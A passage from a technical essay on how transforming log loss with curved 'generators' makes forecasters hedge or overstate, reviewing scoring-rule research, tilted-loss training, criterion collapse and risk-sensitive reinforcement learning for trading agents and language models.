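Hedged reports can also mislead the people who use them. Suppose a firm makes the same profit in either of the first two outcomes and none in the third. If the forecaster thinks all three are equally likely, it reports a 67% chance of a profit. If it instead believes the probabilities are 68%, 0% and 32%, a profit is slightly more likely, but at a tilt of 1 it reports only 59%. A firm that takes the reports at face value will prefer the first prospect, even though it is worse.

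The unrelated fair coin that reversed a ranking under the quadratic mean also changes what a forecaster reports. With the square as generator, a forecaster who believes rain is 90% likely reports 71% when forecasting rain alone, but 79% when each forecast must also cover the coin. With the exponential generator, the report is 75% in both cases because the certainty equivalent is translation equivariant.

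### How much people would hedge for money

According to *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007), Winkler and Murphy applied quadratic and exponential utilities in 1970 to the quadratic score, which is the Brier score with the sign reversed. They found that risk seekers shift their forecasts toward 0% or 100%, while risk avoiders shift theirs toward 50%. In 1971 they calculated that a forecaster with a quadratic utility who believes an event is 90% likely should report about 64%.

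Bickel compared three proper rules under exponential utility: the quadratic score, the logarithmic score, and the spherical score, which divides the probability of the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. To make them comparable, he rescaled each so that a uniform forecast earns nothing and a perfect one earns a fixed prize. If the prize equals the forecaster's risk tolerance, which is 1 divided by the tilt per dollar, Bickel's formula turns a belief of 90% into a report of 71% under the logarithmic score, 68% under the quadratic and 66% under the spherical. If the prize is a tenth of the risk tolerance, the report is about 87% under all three.

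The logarithmic score does best here, even though its penalty has no limit. With exponential utility, the distortion depends on the gap between the scores for being right and being wrong. On Bickel's scale, this gap is smallest for the logarithmic score unless the report is above roughly 90%.

Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019), in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, reach a different ranking. Among rules that penalize a risk-neutral forecaster by at least a set amount for small deviations, they find that the quadratic score keeps the worst misreport smallest. They measure a misreport by the ratio between believed and reported odds, whereas Bickel measures it in percentage points. At a tilt of 1 under log loss, a forecaster who believes 99.99% reports 99%, which lowers the probability by only one point but divides the odds by about 100. Under the quadratic score, that ratio has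 an upper limit. The difference matters little for everyday weather forecasts, but it matters for forecasts of rare disasters.

Both analyses suggest that the effect is small at ordinary stakes. Bickel calculates that, for a risk tolerance of $10,000, all distortions stay below three points if the multiplier on the logarithmic score is below about $1,400. Chambers and colleagues consider an experiment that pays between $0 and $10 under a quadratic rule. With a tilt of 0.01 per dollar, which they think is higher than most people's, the report is off by at most about 10% of the true probability.

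Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller are more worried, because subjects in experiments show considerable aversion even to small gambles, which, by Rabin's theorem, a utility of total wealth can't explain. They add that hedging can hide errors of judgement. In a 2002 experiment by Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter, people playing a repeated game gave extreme and volatile forecasts of their opponents' moves under a quadratic rule. If the players were risk averse, their beliefs were even more extreme. We can't infer a forecaster's attitude to risk from a single report, because a report of 75% can come from an honest forecaster who believes 75% or from one with a tilt of 1 who believes 90%.

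### Correcting for the attitude

If the forecaster's generator u is known, one can cancel it by scoring the forecaster with u⁻¹ of a proper loss, since the forecaster then applies u and is left with the proper loss. Savage called the equivalent for rewards "paying in utiles". For example, a forecaster that squares its losses should be scored with the square root of log loss. A wrong guess about u can badly distort the forecast, though. A risk-neutral forecaster scored with the same square root reports 99.8% when it believes 90%.

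For utilities with constant absolute or relative risk aversion, Chambers and colleagues show how to learn a forecaster's belief and risk attitude together by drawing at random between two suitably chosen quadratic rules. Suppose a forecaster with exponential utility reports 82% under one rule and 76% under another with twice the stakes. An honest forecaster would report the same probability under both. The size of the drop determines the tilt, which can then be used to recover the forecaster's belief of 90%.

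Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, correct the reports without assuming expected utility. The experimenter first asks a person about events with known odds, such as throws of dice. If the person reports 75% for an event that has a 90% chance, a later report of 75% for an uncertain event counts as 90%. Their experiment, which used uncertain events such as snow falling in Amsterdam in March 1861, showed that the method is feasible.

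Such a method is useful because hedging can also come from sources other than a curved utility. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, shows that a person who also distorts probabilities misreports even when the rule exactly cancels the curve of the utility. For example, a learner that minimizes the CVaR of the worst half of its log losses doubles the weight on a 10% chance of being wrong, so it reports 80% when it believes 90%. For any belief between 25% and 75%, it reports exactly 50%, because its loss is then the same whichever outcome occurs.

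Earlier experiments found a similar effect in people, whose risk aversion pulls their reports toward 50%, and also found that people with moderate beliefs often report exactly 50%. A smooth generator can't explain the reports of exactly 50%, because the formula above gives 50% only for a belief of 50%. But if the generator has a kink, with a slope of 1 for losses below ln 2 (the loss from a 50% forecast) and 2 above it, every belief between one third and two thirds leads to a report of 50%. In *Lossed in translation*, Offerman and Palley (2015) explain both findings by loss aversion, which puts such a kink at the point where gains turn into losses.

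### Payment by lottery ticket

Another approach makes the curve irrelevant by using the forecaster's loss to set the probability of a fixed fine, instead of charging the loss itself. Suppose the fine is 100 and its probability is the Brier score. The expected value of u is then u(100) times the overall probability of the fine, so the generator only multiplies that probability by a constant. A forecaster who believes 90% faces a 9% chance of the fine if it reports 90% and an 11.25% chance if it reports 75%, so it prefers to report 90% however much it dislikes losing 100. Sandroni and Shmaya describe a version with two rewards, in which a proper score sets the expert's chance of receiving the larger one.

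Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller trace the idea to Cedric Smith, who in 1961 imagined a diamond hidden in beeswax, so that each piece of wax gives its owner a chance of getting the diamond. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf brought lottery tickets into economic experiments in 1979.

The results with real subjects are mixed. Chambers and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Reinhard Selten and others as evidence that lotteries can do worse than ordinary payments. The theory requires people to combine their own uncertainty about the event with the chance printed on the ticket, and to care only about the overall probability. Someone who distorts the printed chance separately can misreport badly. For example, a person who reacts to the square root of the chance of a fine in effect minimizes the absolute error, and so claims certainty about any event with a probability above 50%. Lotteries also don't work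 with log loss unless reports near 0% and 100% are forbidden, because log loss can exceed 1 and a probability can't.

### A curved generator that keeps forecasts honest

The generator u(x) = (1 − exp(−x))², which turns log loss into the Brier score, is curved, but a forecaster who uses it has no reason to misreport a two-outcome event. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

and its derivative is 2(q − p), so the minimum is at q = p.

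An honest forecast is the best report only if the slope of u is the same at −ln p and −ln(1 − p) for every p. For example, the slope must be the same at 0.105 and 2.303, the losses of a 90% forecast when it is right and when it is wrong. This generator meets the condition even though it is curved, because its slope at −ln q is 2q(1 − q), which stays the same if we exchange q and 1 − q.

The second derivative, 2 exp(−x) · (2 exp(−x) − 1), changes sign where exp(−x) is one half, so the generator switches from convex to concave at ln 2, or about 0.69. One loss in each pair lies below ln 2 and the other above, so a slope that rises up to ln 2 must fall afterwards, and the switch has to come at that point. A generator that is convex or concave throughout can satisfy the condition only if it is a straight line.

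Many other curves satisfy it. The generator √(exp(x) − 1) is concave below ln 2 and convex above, the opposite of the Brier generator. It turns log loss into √((1 − q)/q), which is also proper for two outcomes.

| Probability given to the actual outcome | Log loss | Brier score | √((1 − q)/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.81 | 3 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.98 | 9.95 |

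The three losses treat a disaster very differently, but an expected-loss minimizer reports its belief under each of them. The curve still affects how forecasters rank. Suppose one predictor assigns 50% to the actual outcome in each of four rounds, and another assigns it 95% in three rounds and 2% in one. The second has the lower total Brier score, 0.97 against 1, but the higher total log loss, 4.07 against 2.77. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, proper losses can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data.

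### Three or more outcomes

The Brier generator no longer makes honest forecasts optimal when there are three outcomes. Suppose a forecaster believes the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and its loss is (1 − q)², where q is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. It minimizes its expected loss by reporting about 61%, 35% and 3%.

No curved generator keeps forecasts honest when there are more than two outcomes. Honesty requires u to have the same slope at every outcome's loss. With two outcomes, this only makes the slope at a probability of 90% equal the slope at 10%. With three, a probability of 10% can occur with any other probability below 90%, so the slope must be equal at all of these. Starting from 1% instead extends the range to 99%, and ever smaller probabilities extend it further, so the slope is constant and u is a straight line. Bickel credits Emir Shuford and colleagues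 with proving in 1966 that, with more than two outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the actual outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel give a short modern proof for differentiable rules.

With three or more outcomes, the full Brier score stays proper because it also adds the squares of the probabilities given to the outcomes that didn't occur. It is therefore no longer a function of log loss, and no generator can produce it. A forecaster who reports 50%, 50% and 0% scores 0.5 if the first outcome occurs. One who reports 48%, 26% and 26% gets a better score, 0.41, despite giving that outcome a lower probability. Bickel applied the quadratic and spherical scores to five years of multiple-choice exams at Stanford, in which 1,030 students assigned a probability to each of four answers. On one question, more than a quarter of the class would have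 been involved in such a reversal.

### Honest forecasts that miss

Properness guarantees only that the true distribution has the lowest expected loss. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compare the penalties for forecasts that are wrong in opposite directions. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and two forecasters get the mean right but announce standard deviations of 2 and ½. The expected log loss exceeds its minimum by 0.32 for the forecast that is too wide and by 0.81 for the one that is too narrow.

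The continuous ranked probability loss (CRP loss), which meteorologists often use, reverses the order. It adds up the Brier scores for the events "the outcome is at most x" over all values of x. Its excess is 0.092 for the wide forecast and 0.046 for the narrow one. This excess doubles when the forecast and the truth both double, and it stays the same when they trade places, so a forecast of 2 with a truth of 1 has twice the excess of a forecast of ½ with a truth of 1.

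Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in the United States. Among ten leading forecasters, the four with the widest forecasts ranked on average two places higher under log loss than under CRP loss, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower. They also adjusted the temperature distributions of 30 climate models where these were too wide or too narrow. Making the wide distributions too narrow by the same factor reduced the average excess CRP loss for all 30 models, and making the narrow ones too wide by the same factor reduced the average excess log loss for all 30.

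These asymmetries give even a risk-neutral forecaster a reason to hedge. Suppose it estimates a standard deviation of 1 from its data but suspects that the true standard deviation is either 2 or ½, with equal chances. If it must forecast a normal distribution, the best standard deviation is about 1.46 under log loss and 1.15 under CRP loss. An observer might mistake the wider forecast for risk aversion, although the forecaster is only minimizing its average loss.

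### What curvature relative to log loss can mean

Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues interpret the curve as an attitude to risk. The forecaster's reports support this when the curve bends in only one direction, because the forecaster then hedges as a cautious person would or overstates as a reckless person would. The reports don't support it for mixed curves such as the one behind the Brier score, which supposedly combines both attitudes. With two outcomes, a forecaster who minimizes expected loss makes exactly the same reports under that curve as under log loss, so neither attitude can be detected in them.

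With three or more outcomes, log loss has a better claim to be the starting point, because among losses that depend only on the probability given to the actual outcome, it is the only one that keeps forecasts honest. It still implies an attitude to risk with money. A bettor who divides its wealth between two outcomes in proportion to q and 1 − q, at odds that double each winning stake, multiplies its wealth by 2q if the first outcome occurs. The logarithm of 2q is ln 2 minus the log loss, so minimizing expected log loss is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. *Economic Interpretation of Probabilities Estimated by Maximum Likelihood or Score* similarly shows that fitting a probability model in the usual way, by minimizing log loss, gives the probabilities with the highest betting return for an investor with logarithmic utility.

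Logarithmic utility is risk averse. At even odds, a bettor who gives one outcome a 90% chance maximizes average wealth by staking everything on it, which multiplies wealth by 1.8 on average. A bettor with logarithmic utility stakes 90% on that outcome and 10% on the other, which lowers the average multiple to 1.64 but avoids ruin. The exponential generator with tilt t corresponds to a utility of wealth whose relative risk aversion (the Arrow-Pratt coefficient multiplied by wealth) is 1 + t. A forecaster who minimizes a plain sum of log losses therefore has a relative risk aversion of 1, while one with a tilt of −1 is risk neutral and always claims certainty.

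## Do trained learners show the attitude their generator implies?

A forecaster that exactly minimizes its expected transformed loss hedges under a convex generator and overstates its confidence under a concave one. Trained models only approximate this minimum. They learn from limited data, often with an algorithm that approximates the objective, and people usually judge them by accuracy rather than by the transformed loss. Whether they show the risk attitude their generator implies is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed.

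### The weather experiment

Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues tested their interpretation of the generator on German Weather Agency daily records from four stations. They sorted the days into four classes: sunny (more than 4 hours of sunshine and little precipitation), unsettled (more than 4 hours of sunshine and more than 2 mm of precipitation), cloudy (little of either) and rainy or snowy (little sunshine and more than 2 mm of precipitation). The inputs were the date and the day's air pressure, humidity and average, highest and lowest temperatures, so the task was closer to classifying a day's weather than to forecasting the next day's.

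| Station | Days dropped for missing values | Training days | Test days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zugspitze | 15 | 6,708 | 1,678 |
| Potsdam | 7 | 7,007 | 1,752 |
| Putbus | 431 | 6,658 | 1,665 |
| Weissenburg-Emetzheim | 22 | 6,995 | 1,749 |

Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues trained nine standard classifiers on the first 80% of the days at each station, in chronological order: logistic regression, naive Bayes, a support vector machine, a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent, a decision tree, nearest neighbours, a random forest, bagged trees and boosted trees. On the remaining 20%, they used the classifiers as experts and combined their probabilities day by day with the Aggregating Algorithm, with log loss as the underlying loss. They ran the algorithm with five generators: the square root, the plain sum, the square, the tenth power and the focal generator x(1 − exp(−x))², which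 turns log loss into the focal loss.

The hypothesis was that convex generators and the focal generator would produce learners averse to extreme losses. Concave generators were expected to produce learners that accept extreme losses in their search for the perfect prediction.

For the Zugspitze, they describe histograms of the learner's log losses that fit all three. The square root and the plain sum gave many losses close to zero and some high ones. The square gave few high losses but many small, suboptimal ones. The tenth power went furthest in this direction, with hardly any tail and very many mediocre predictions. The focal generator behaved much like the square. They also show histograms for the other three stations but don't discuss them separately, and they call the study exploratory.

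### How much the histograms prove

This pattern is expected from the theory of honest forecasts. A forecaster with a 90% belief and the tenth power as generator minimizes its expected transformed loss by reporting about 54%, so its losses bunch together at a mediocre level. But a learner can get a thin tail without knowing anything about the weather. If it gives each of the four classes 25% every day, its log loss is always 1.39 and has no tail. To show that the convex generators thinned the tail without raising the average loss too much, one would need numbers, such as the average of the worst 5% of losses next to the overall average. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues give only the pictures and a line that marks the average.

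That line leaves out infinite losses. The histograms run from 0 to 3.4, and every loss above 3.4 was infinite, which they attribute to numerical instability near a probability of zero. A separate bar shows these losses where they occurred. They are the most extreme losses in an experiment about extreme losses, and leaving them out of the average can make a learner with more of them look better than one with fewer.

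Infinite losses also blur the differences between the generators. An expert that gives 0% to the weather that occurs has an infinite log loss, and nearest neighbours and decision trees can easily give 0%. Since all five generators are unbounded, one such mistake permanently removes all of the expert's weight under each of them, including the square root and the tenth power.

Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues changed the learning rate along with the generator, which is a further complication. They used a rate of 2 for the square root, 1 for the plain sum and the focal generator, 0.5 for the square and 0.001 for the tenth power. The next table gives the share of its weight that an expert keeps after one round at these rates.

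| Loss in the round | √x, rate 2 | x, rate 1 | x², rate 0.5 | x¹⁰, rate 0.001 | Focal, rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 90% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 14% | 37% | 61% | 99.9% | 67% |
| 2 | 6% | 14% | 14% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 7% |

At these rates, the square root reduces an expert's weight more than the plain sum does for any loss between 0 and 4, because 2√x is greater than x there. The concave generator is supposed to penalize large losses lightly, but for the finite losses in the histograms it does so only relative to its harsh penalties on small ones. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues say that the learning rate had little effect on the histograms and that they chose the values slightly arbitrarily. If so, it does no harm that the learning rate's effect is mixed with the generator's, but a reader can't check this without results for several rates per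 generator.

It is also hard to tell how the risk-neutral case looked. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues list the plain sum among both the concave and the convex generators, which is formally correct because a straight line is both. But the sum is the natural baseline, since the claim that convex generators thin the tail means they make it thinner than the sum does.

A sharper test would score all five learners under all five generators. If the curve is the learner's attitude, each learner should score best, or nearly best, under its own generator. This test would also be consistent with the paper's warning against asking which aggregation is better on a given problem.

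### Is the focal generator averse to extreme losses?

The hypothesis about the focal generator can be checked with calculus. Write u(x) = x(1 − exp(−x))². Differentiating once gives

u′(x) = (1 − exp(−x))² + 2x · exp(−x) · (1 − exp(−x))

and differentiating again gives

u″(x) = 2 exp(−x) · [ (2 − x) − 2(1 − x) exp(−x) ]

The bracket is positive for small losses and reaches zero at a loss of about 2.26, where the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of about 10%. Beyond that point u″ is negative, so the focal generator is convex for losses up to about 2.26 and concave above it.

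The focal generator's slope rises from 0 for a perfect forecast to about 1.22 at the inflection, then falls back towards 1. The generator behaves like x³ for tiny losses and like the plain sum for large ones. An even chance of losing 0 or 8 has a certainty equivalent of 4.13, just above the average of 4, compared with 5.66 under the square. An even chance of losing 3 or 5 has a certainty equivalent of 3.97, slightly below the average. By the definitions of expected utility theory, the focal learner is strongly averse to fluctuations among small losses and close to neutral, with a slight taste for risk, among extreme ones, so the third hypothesis is wrong as a statement about the curve.

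The claim can still be right about forecasts. With two outcomes, the best report depends on how the slope of u at the loss from being right compares with its slope at the loss from being wrong. For any report above 50%, the loss from being right is below ln 2 (0.69), where the focal slope is at most 0.6, and the loss from being wrong is above ln 2, where the slope is always greater. The forecaster therefore hedges whatever its belief is. A belief of 90% gives a report of about 69%, and a belief of 99% gives about 85%. The square gives 71% and 87%, so we would expect the two generators to produce similar histograms, as they did.

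The focal learner avoids extreme losses even though its generator isn't convex where the losses are extreme. It avoids them because it gains little from turning a good forecast into a perfect one. This fits the original purpose of the focal loss, and it means that a thinner tail doesn't reveal the shape of the generator in the tail.

### What a tilt does to the average and the variance

The exponential generator has a longer experimental record, mostly from around 2021, when Li and colleagues first published their work on tilted losses. For a small tilt t, the entropic risk is approximately the average loss plus t/2 times the variance. Training with a positive tilt should therefore produce a model with a higher average loss but a smaller variance than training on the average alone.

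To see why, compare the best model at a tilt t₁ with the best at a larger tilt t₂, and call their averages m₁ and m₂ and their variances v₁ and v₂. Each is at least as good as the other by its own criterion:

m₁ + ½t₁v₁ ≤ m₂ + ½t₁v₂ and m₂ + ½t₂v₂ ≤ m₁ + ½t₂v₁

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the averages leaves (t₂ − t₁)(v₂ − v₁) ≤ 0, so the variance can't rise with the tilt. If t₁ is at least zero, the first inequality gives m₁ ≤ m₂, so the average can't fall. Li and colleagues prove a version of the variance result for the exact entropic risk, for a class of models that includes linear regression with squared error and logistic regression. They show that, at any tilt, a small increase lowers the variance of the losses under the tilted weights, which is the ordinary variance when the tilt is zero.

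A tiny example is estimating one number from the four observations 0, 0, 0 and 4, with squared error as the loss.

| Tilt | Best estimate | Losses | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.32 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 13.5 | 3.46 | 33.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.96, 1.96, 1.96, 6.76 | 3.16 | 4.3 |
| Very large | 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |

Here the learner's losses match the attitude its generator implies. The negative tilt produces three near-perfect fits and one extreme miss, while the positive tilt evens out the losses. This match is guaranteed only for the training losses, and only if training finds the best model.

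### Tilted training on real data

Li and colleagues tested a positive tilt in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. They applied the tilt to the loss of each of the 23 sensors in their Vehicle data set.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst 10% of devices | Standard deviation across devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.3% | 42.1% | 17.3 points |
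| Tilt 0.1 | 85.3% | 70.7% | 6.1 points |

The worst devices gained almost 29 points, and the average stayed the same. A rival method designed for this problem did about equally well, with 70.4% on the worst devices. The average stayed the same partly because of how Li and colleagues chose the tilt. They tried eight values from 0.1 to 200 and, among those that did not worsen the average, kept the one with the best fairness on validation data.

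Another of their experiments tests attitude more directly because it reports the losses themselves. In meta-learning, a model learns a starting point from which it can adapt to a new task after seeing a few examples, and here each task was to fit a sine wave. Compared with the ordinary model, a tilt of 2 reduced the average error on new tasks from 1.23 to 1.14, the average over the worst tenth of tasks from 5.16 to 4.29, and the largest error from 19.1 to 13.6. The smaller errors in the tail are what a risk-averse learner should produce. The average can't also fall on the training tasks if each model minimizes its own objective there, but it can fall on new tasks because the ordinary model has the lowest average only on the tasks it was trained on.

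Sometimes a much simpler change has nearly the same effect as the tilt. On an HIV-1 data set with one rare and one common class, ordinary logistic regression correctly classified 82.2% of the rare class and 96.6% of the common one. Training with a tilt of 50 changed these figures to 91.7% and 92.5%. Ordinary training with a lower probability threshold for choosing the rare class gave 91.6% and 91.7%. In this two-class problem, scored by accuracy, moving the threshold reproduced most of the apparent risk attitude.

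To test a negative tilt, Li and colleagues used the Drug Discovery data set, where the task is to predict the biological activity of chemical compounds. They replaced some of the training targets with random numbers, then measured the root mean squared error on clean test data.

| Training | 20% random targets | 40% random targets | 80% random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
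| Absolute error | 1.15 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| A specialized robust method | 1.10 | 1.51 | 4.07 |
| Tilt −2 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| Squared error, random targets removed | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

Even when 80% of the targets were random, the tilted model found much of the structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 80% of the labels corrupted, a tilt of −2 gave an accuracy of 45.5%, compared with 28.4% for ordinary training and 43.3% for the Zhang and Sabuncu loss. With 20% of the labels corrupted, the Zhang and Sabuncu loss was slightly more accurate than the tilted model, at 80.5% compared with 79.5%.

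The errors in these tests were random, and Li and colleagues warn that a negative tilt can fail when errors follow a pattern. In simulated regressions where 40% or 80% of the points followed a misleading pattern, the model with the negative tilt fitted those points. A negative tilt makes a learner fit whichever group of points it can fit best, even if that group is the wrong one.

Positive tilts therefore protected the worst cases and negative tilts gave them little weight, as their curves imply. But the outlier experiments measure the final model's ordinary error on clean data, so they show how useful the curve is for a risk-neutral purpose.

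### When every generator picks the same classifier

In some problems, even careful training cannot make a learner show the attitude its generator implies. When every loss is either 0 or 1, the average of u(loss) is u(1) times the error rate, so the classifier with the lowest error rate is best under every generator.

Holland calls this criterion collapse, and traces two special cases to earlier work. Hu and colleagues proved in 2018 that the classifier with the lowest error rate is also optimal for distributionally robust optimization, when the set of distributions is a ball around the data distribution. Zhai and colleagues proved the same for CVaR in 2021. Holland adds quantiles, and his result for optimized certainty equivalents, which include the tilted loss, has a short proof. For a fixed anchor a, the quantity to minimize is

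a + (1 − e) · φ(−a) + e · φ(1 − a)

Since φ never decreases, φ(1 − a) is at least φ(−a), so the whole expression can't fall when e rises. This holds for every anchor, and therefore for the minimum over anchors. For CVaR the minimum is e/q, capped at 1, where q is the chosen worst fraction. For the entropic risk it is (1/t) ln(1 + e(exp(t) − 1)), which rises strictly with e, so minimizing the entropic risk and minimizing e give exactly the same best classifiers.

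Criteria that aren't monotone can fail badly here. The variance of a zero-one loss with error rate e is e(1 − e), which is zero both for a classifier that is always right and for one that is always wrong.

Classifiers are usually trained on a smoother substitute for the zero-one loss, such as log loss, because the slope of the zero-one loss is zero almost everywhere. With these substitutes, different generators do give different models, but the models often have the same error rate. Holland proves that for two classes, every minimizer of the optimized certainty equivalent also minimizes the error rate if the substitute is a convex function of the classifier's score for the correct label and slopes downward at a score of zero, φ is differentiable and strictly increasing, and the model is flexible enough to represent any scoring rule.

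The reason is related to hedging. A flexible model can choose its score separately for each input, and applying a convex, increasing φ to the loss changes the size of the best score but not its sign. At a tilt of 1, for example, a belief of 51% becomes a report of about 50.5%, so the classifier still chooses the more likely class. CVaR doesn't satisfy the conditions because its φ is flat on one side. A learner that uses it reports exactly 50% for a wide range of beliefs, so its choice of class in those cases is arbitrary.

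The result depends on the model's flexibility, and Holland constructs an example in which it fails for an inflexible model. Suppose a learner must choose between two fixed scoring rules. The first gives the correct label a probability of 88% on nine tenths of the inputs and 1.8% on the rest, for log losses of 0.13 and 4.02. The second gives the correct label a probability of 12% on nine tenths of the inputs and 98% on the rest, for log losses of 2.13 and 0.02. The first rule has the lower average loss and an error rate of 10%. At a tilt of 1.2, however, the learner shows its aversion to extreme losses by preferring the second rule, whose largest loss is smaller, although that rule is wrong 90% of the time.

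Two changes can make risk-averse training differ from average-loss training even with zero-one losses. The first is to apply the risk measure to the error rates of groups, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, as in the fairness measures of Williamson and Menon. Hu and colleagues did something similar by structuring the set of distributions around discrete categories. The second, from Zhai and colleagues, is to train a weighted combination of classifiers. Suppose classifier A is wrong only on the first of four examples and classifier B only on the second. Each has an average loss of ¼ and a CVaR of 1 over the worst quarter. Using each classifier half the time gives expected losses of ½, ½, 0 and 0, which lowers the CVaR to ½ and leaves the average at ¼.

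### Models that can fit every example

Large neural networks raise a different problem, because they can often fit all their training data. A generator u is increasing and u(0) = 0, so a quasi-sum is zero exactly when every loss is zero. A model with zero loss on every training example is therefore the best model under the square, the square root and every other generator.

Log loss approaches zero but never reaches it as the model's probabilities for the correct classes approach 100%, and fixed weights on the examples matter less and less along the way. When a prediction is confident and right, its log loss is close to exp(−m), where m is the margin by which the score of the correct class leads. Multiplying that loss by 10 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 10, or 2.3. Since training keeps increasing the margins, a fixed reduction of 2.3 eventually becomes negligible. The effect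 of a tilt fades even sooner. At a tilt of 1, an example with a loss of 0.01 has only 1% more weight than one with a loss of zero.

Experiments with networks are consistent with this. In 2019, Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that weighting the classes differently changed a deep network early in training, but that the effect shrank as training continued. Penalizing large parameters or normalizing the signals inside the network restored some of the effect. In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to minimize the loss of the worst-off group. This failed on its own because a model with almost no average training loss also has almost no training loss in its worst group, and that group did badly only on new data. Adding a strong penalty on the parameters or stopping training early raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points.

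Holland's own experiments compare more criteria. He trained networks from scratch on four image data sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FashionMNIST and SVHN), for 250 passes through the data and with five random trials each. For every criterion he tried ten settings and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. All the criteria could reach near-perfect training accuracy, and their test accuracy was essentially the same. For the tilted loss, he selected a tilt of zero, which is ordinary training, in every trial on every data set. For CVaR, the selected settings on average covered the worst 86% of examples on CIFAR-10 and the worst 54% on FashionMNIST.

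This is strong evidence that a positive tilt does not improve accuracy on clean, balanced images. It is weaker evidence that a tilt has no effect, because choosing the setting by accuracy favours criteria that behave like the average. The average test loss and the size of the network's parameters differed considerably between criteria.

The two criteria with the lowest average test loss both keep the training loss away from zero. Flooding trains normally until the average loss falls below a threshold, then reverses direction to push it back up. A softer version by Holland and a colleague does this example by example, raising losses that are too low and lowering those that are too high, and it also kept the parameters small. Holland proves that, for a suitable threshold, the best models under these methods do differ from the ones with the fewest errors. But neither method corresponds to a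 risk attitude that a generator could imply, because a learner that prefers a loss of 0.1 to a loss of zero violates monotonicity, which both expected utility theory and coherent risk measures require.

We therefore cannot infer a network's attitude to risk from its training losses if it fits all the training data. Any such attitude must appear in its losses on new data, where it depends at least as much on the parameter penalty and when training stops as on the generator.

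### Learning a trading strategy with a known answer

Reinforcement learning offers cleaner tests, because the outcomes of an action remain uncertain however large the network is. In some problems one can also calculate what a learner with a given attitude should do. Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, trained networks to trade a stock whose daily price changes are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ². An agent with an exponential utility and risk aversion α should always hold μ/(ασ²) shares. If μ = 0.1 and σ² = 1, an agent with α = 0.5 should hold 0.2 shares, and one with α = 1 should hold 0.1.

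An agent trained with the standard loss may fail to show its intended risk attitude merely because of rounding and step sizes. The network has to estimate V, the certainty equivalent of all future returns, and the standard loss is the squared difference between the exponentials of the estimate and the target. For small errors, this is approximately the ordinary squared error multiplied by exp(−2αV). With α = 1, adding 10 to every future return should simply add 10 to V, but it also divides the loss by about 485 million. The network then almost stops learning where returns are high and becomes unstable where they are low.

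Udovichenko and colleagues instead use a loss that depends only on the error δ, the estimate minus the target:

exp(αδ) − αδ − 1

Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives E[exp(αδ)] = 1. Solving for the estimate gives −(1/α) ln E[exp(−α × target)], the correct certainty equivalent. For an even chance of gaining or losing 1, with α = 1, this is −0.43. In the paper's experiments, the new loss did better than the alternatives in problems with a known solution and in a more complex one. A trained agent therefore shows the risk attitude its generator implies only if the training algorithm is suitable.

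### Language models that seek risk

Companies now train language models by reinforcement learning too, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. A side effect is that the model settles on a few kinds of solution. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, counter this with a risk-seeking objective. For each problem they maximize

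(1/β) · ln E[exp(β × reward)]

with a positive β. If the loss is 1 minus the reward, this is the same as minimizing the entropic risk with tilt −β.

They illustrate the benefit with 100 possible actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action earns 1.0, but the learner starts out strongly inclined towards one that earns 0.6. With a β below 4 it stayed at 0.6, and with a β of 4 or more it found the best action. Very large values slowed it down again. Because the rewards are fixed, the best policy for any β is to choose the best action with certainty. The curve therefore changed only how the learner reached that policy, much as a negative tilt can help in estimating an ordinary average.

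With real problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, the objective for a problem that the model solves with probability p is (1/β) ln(1 + p(exp(β) − 1)). This rises with p for every β, so on a single problem, maximizing the objective is equivalent to maximizing accuracy, as with any zero-one loss. Across several problems, the two can differ because the objective is concave in p when β is positive. At β = 4, an improvement of one percentage point counts about 13 times as much for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time as for one that it solves 90% of the time. The total objective for two problems is 1.66 if the model solves each 50% of the time, but 1.44 if it solves one 10% of the time and the other 90%, although average accuracy is the same.

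So a learner that seeks risk within each problem is averse to unevenness across problems. Jiang and colleagues likewise observe that raising β makes training emphasize the harder problems. In their tests of several models on six mathematical benchmarks, the method consistently raised the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, while single-attempt accuracy stayed the same or improved. An observer who looked only at single-attempt accuracy would not guess that the training objective was risk seeking.

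### Language models that avoid the worst answers

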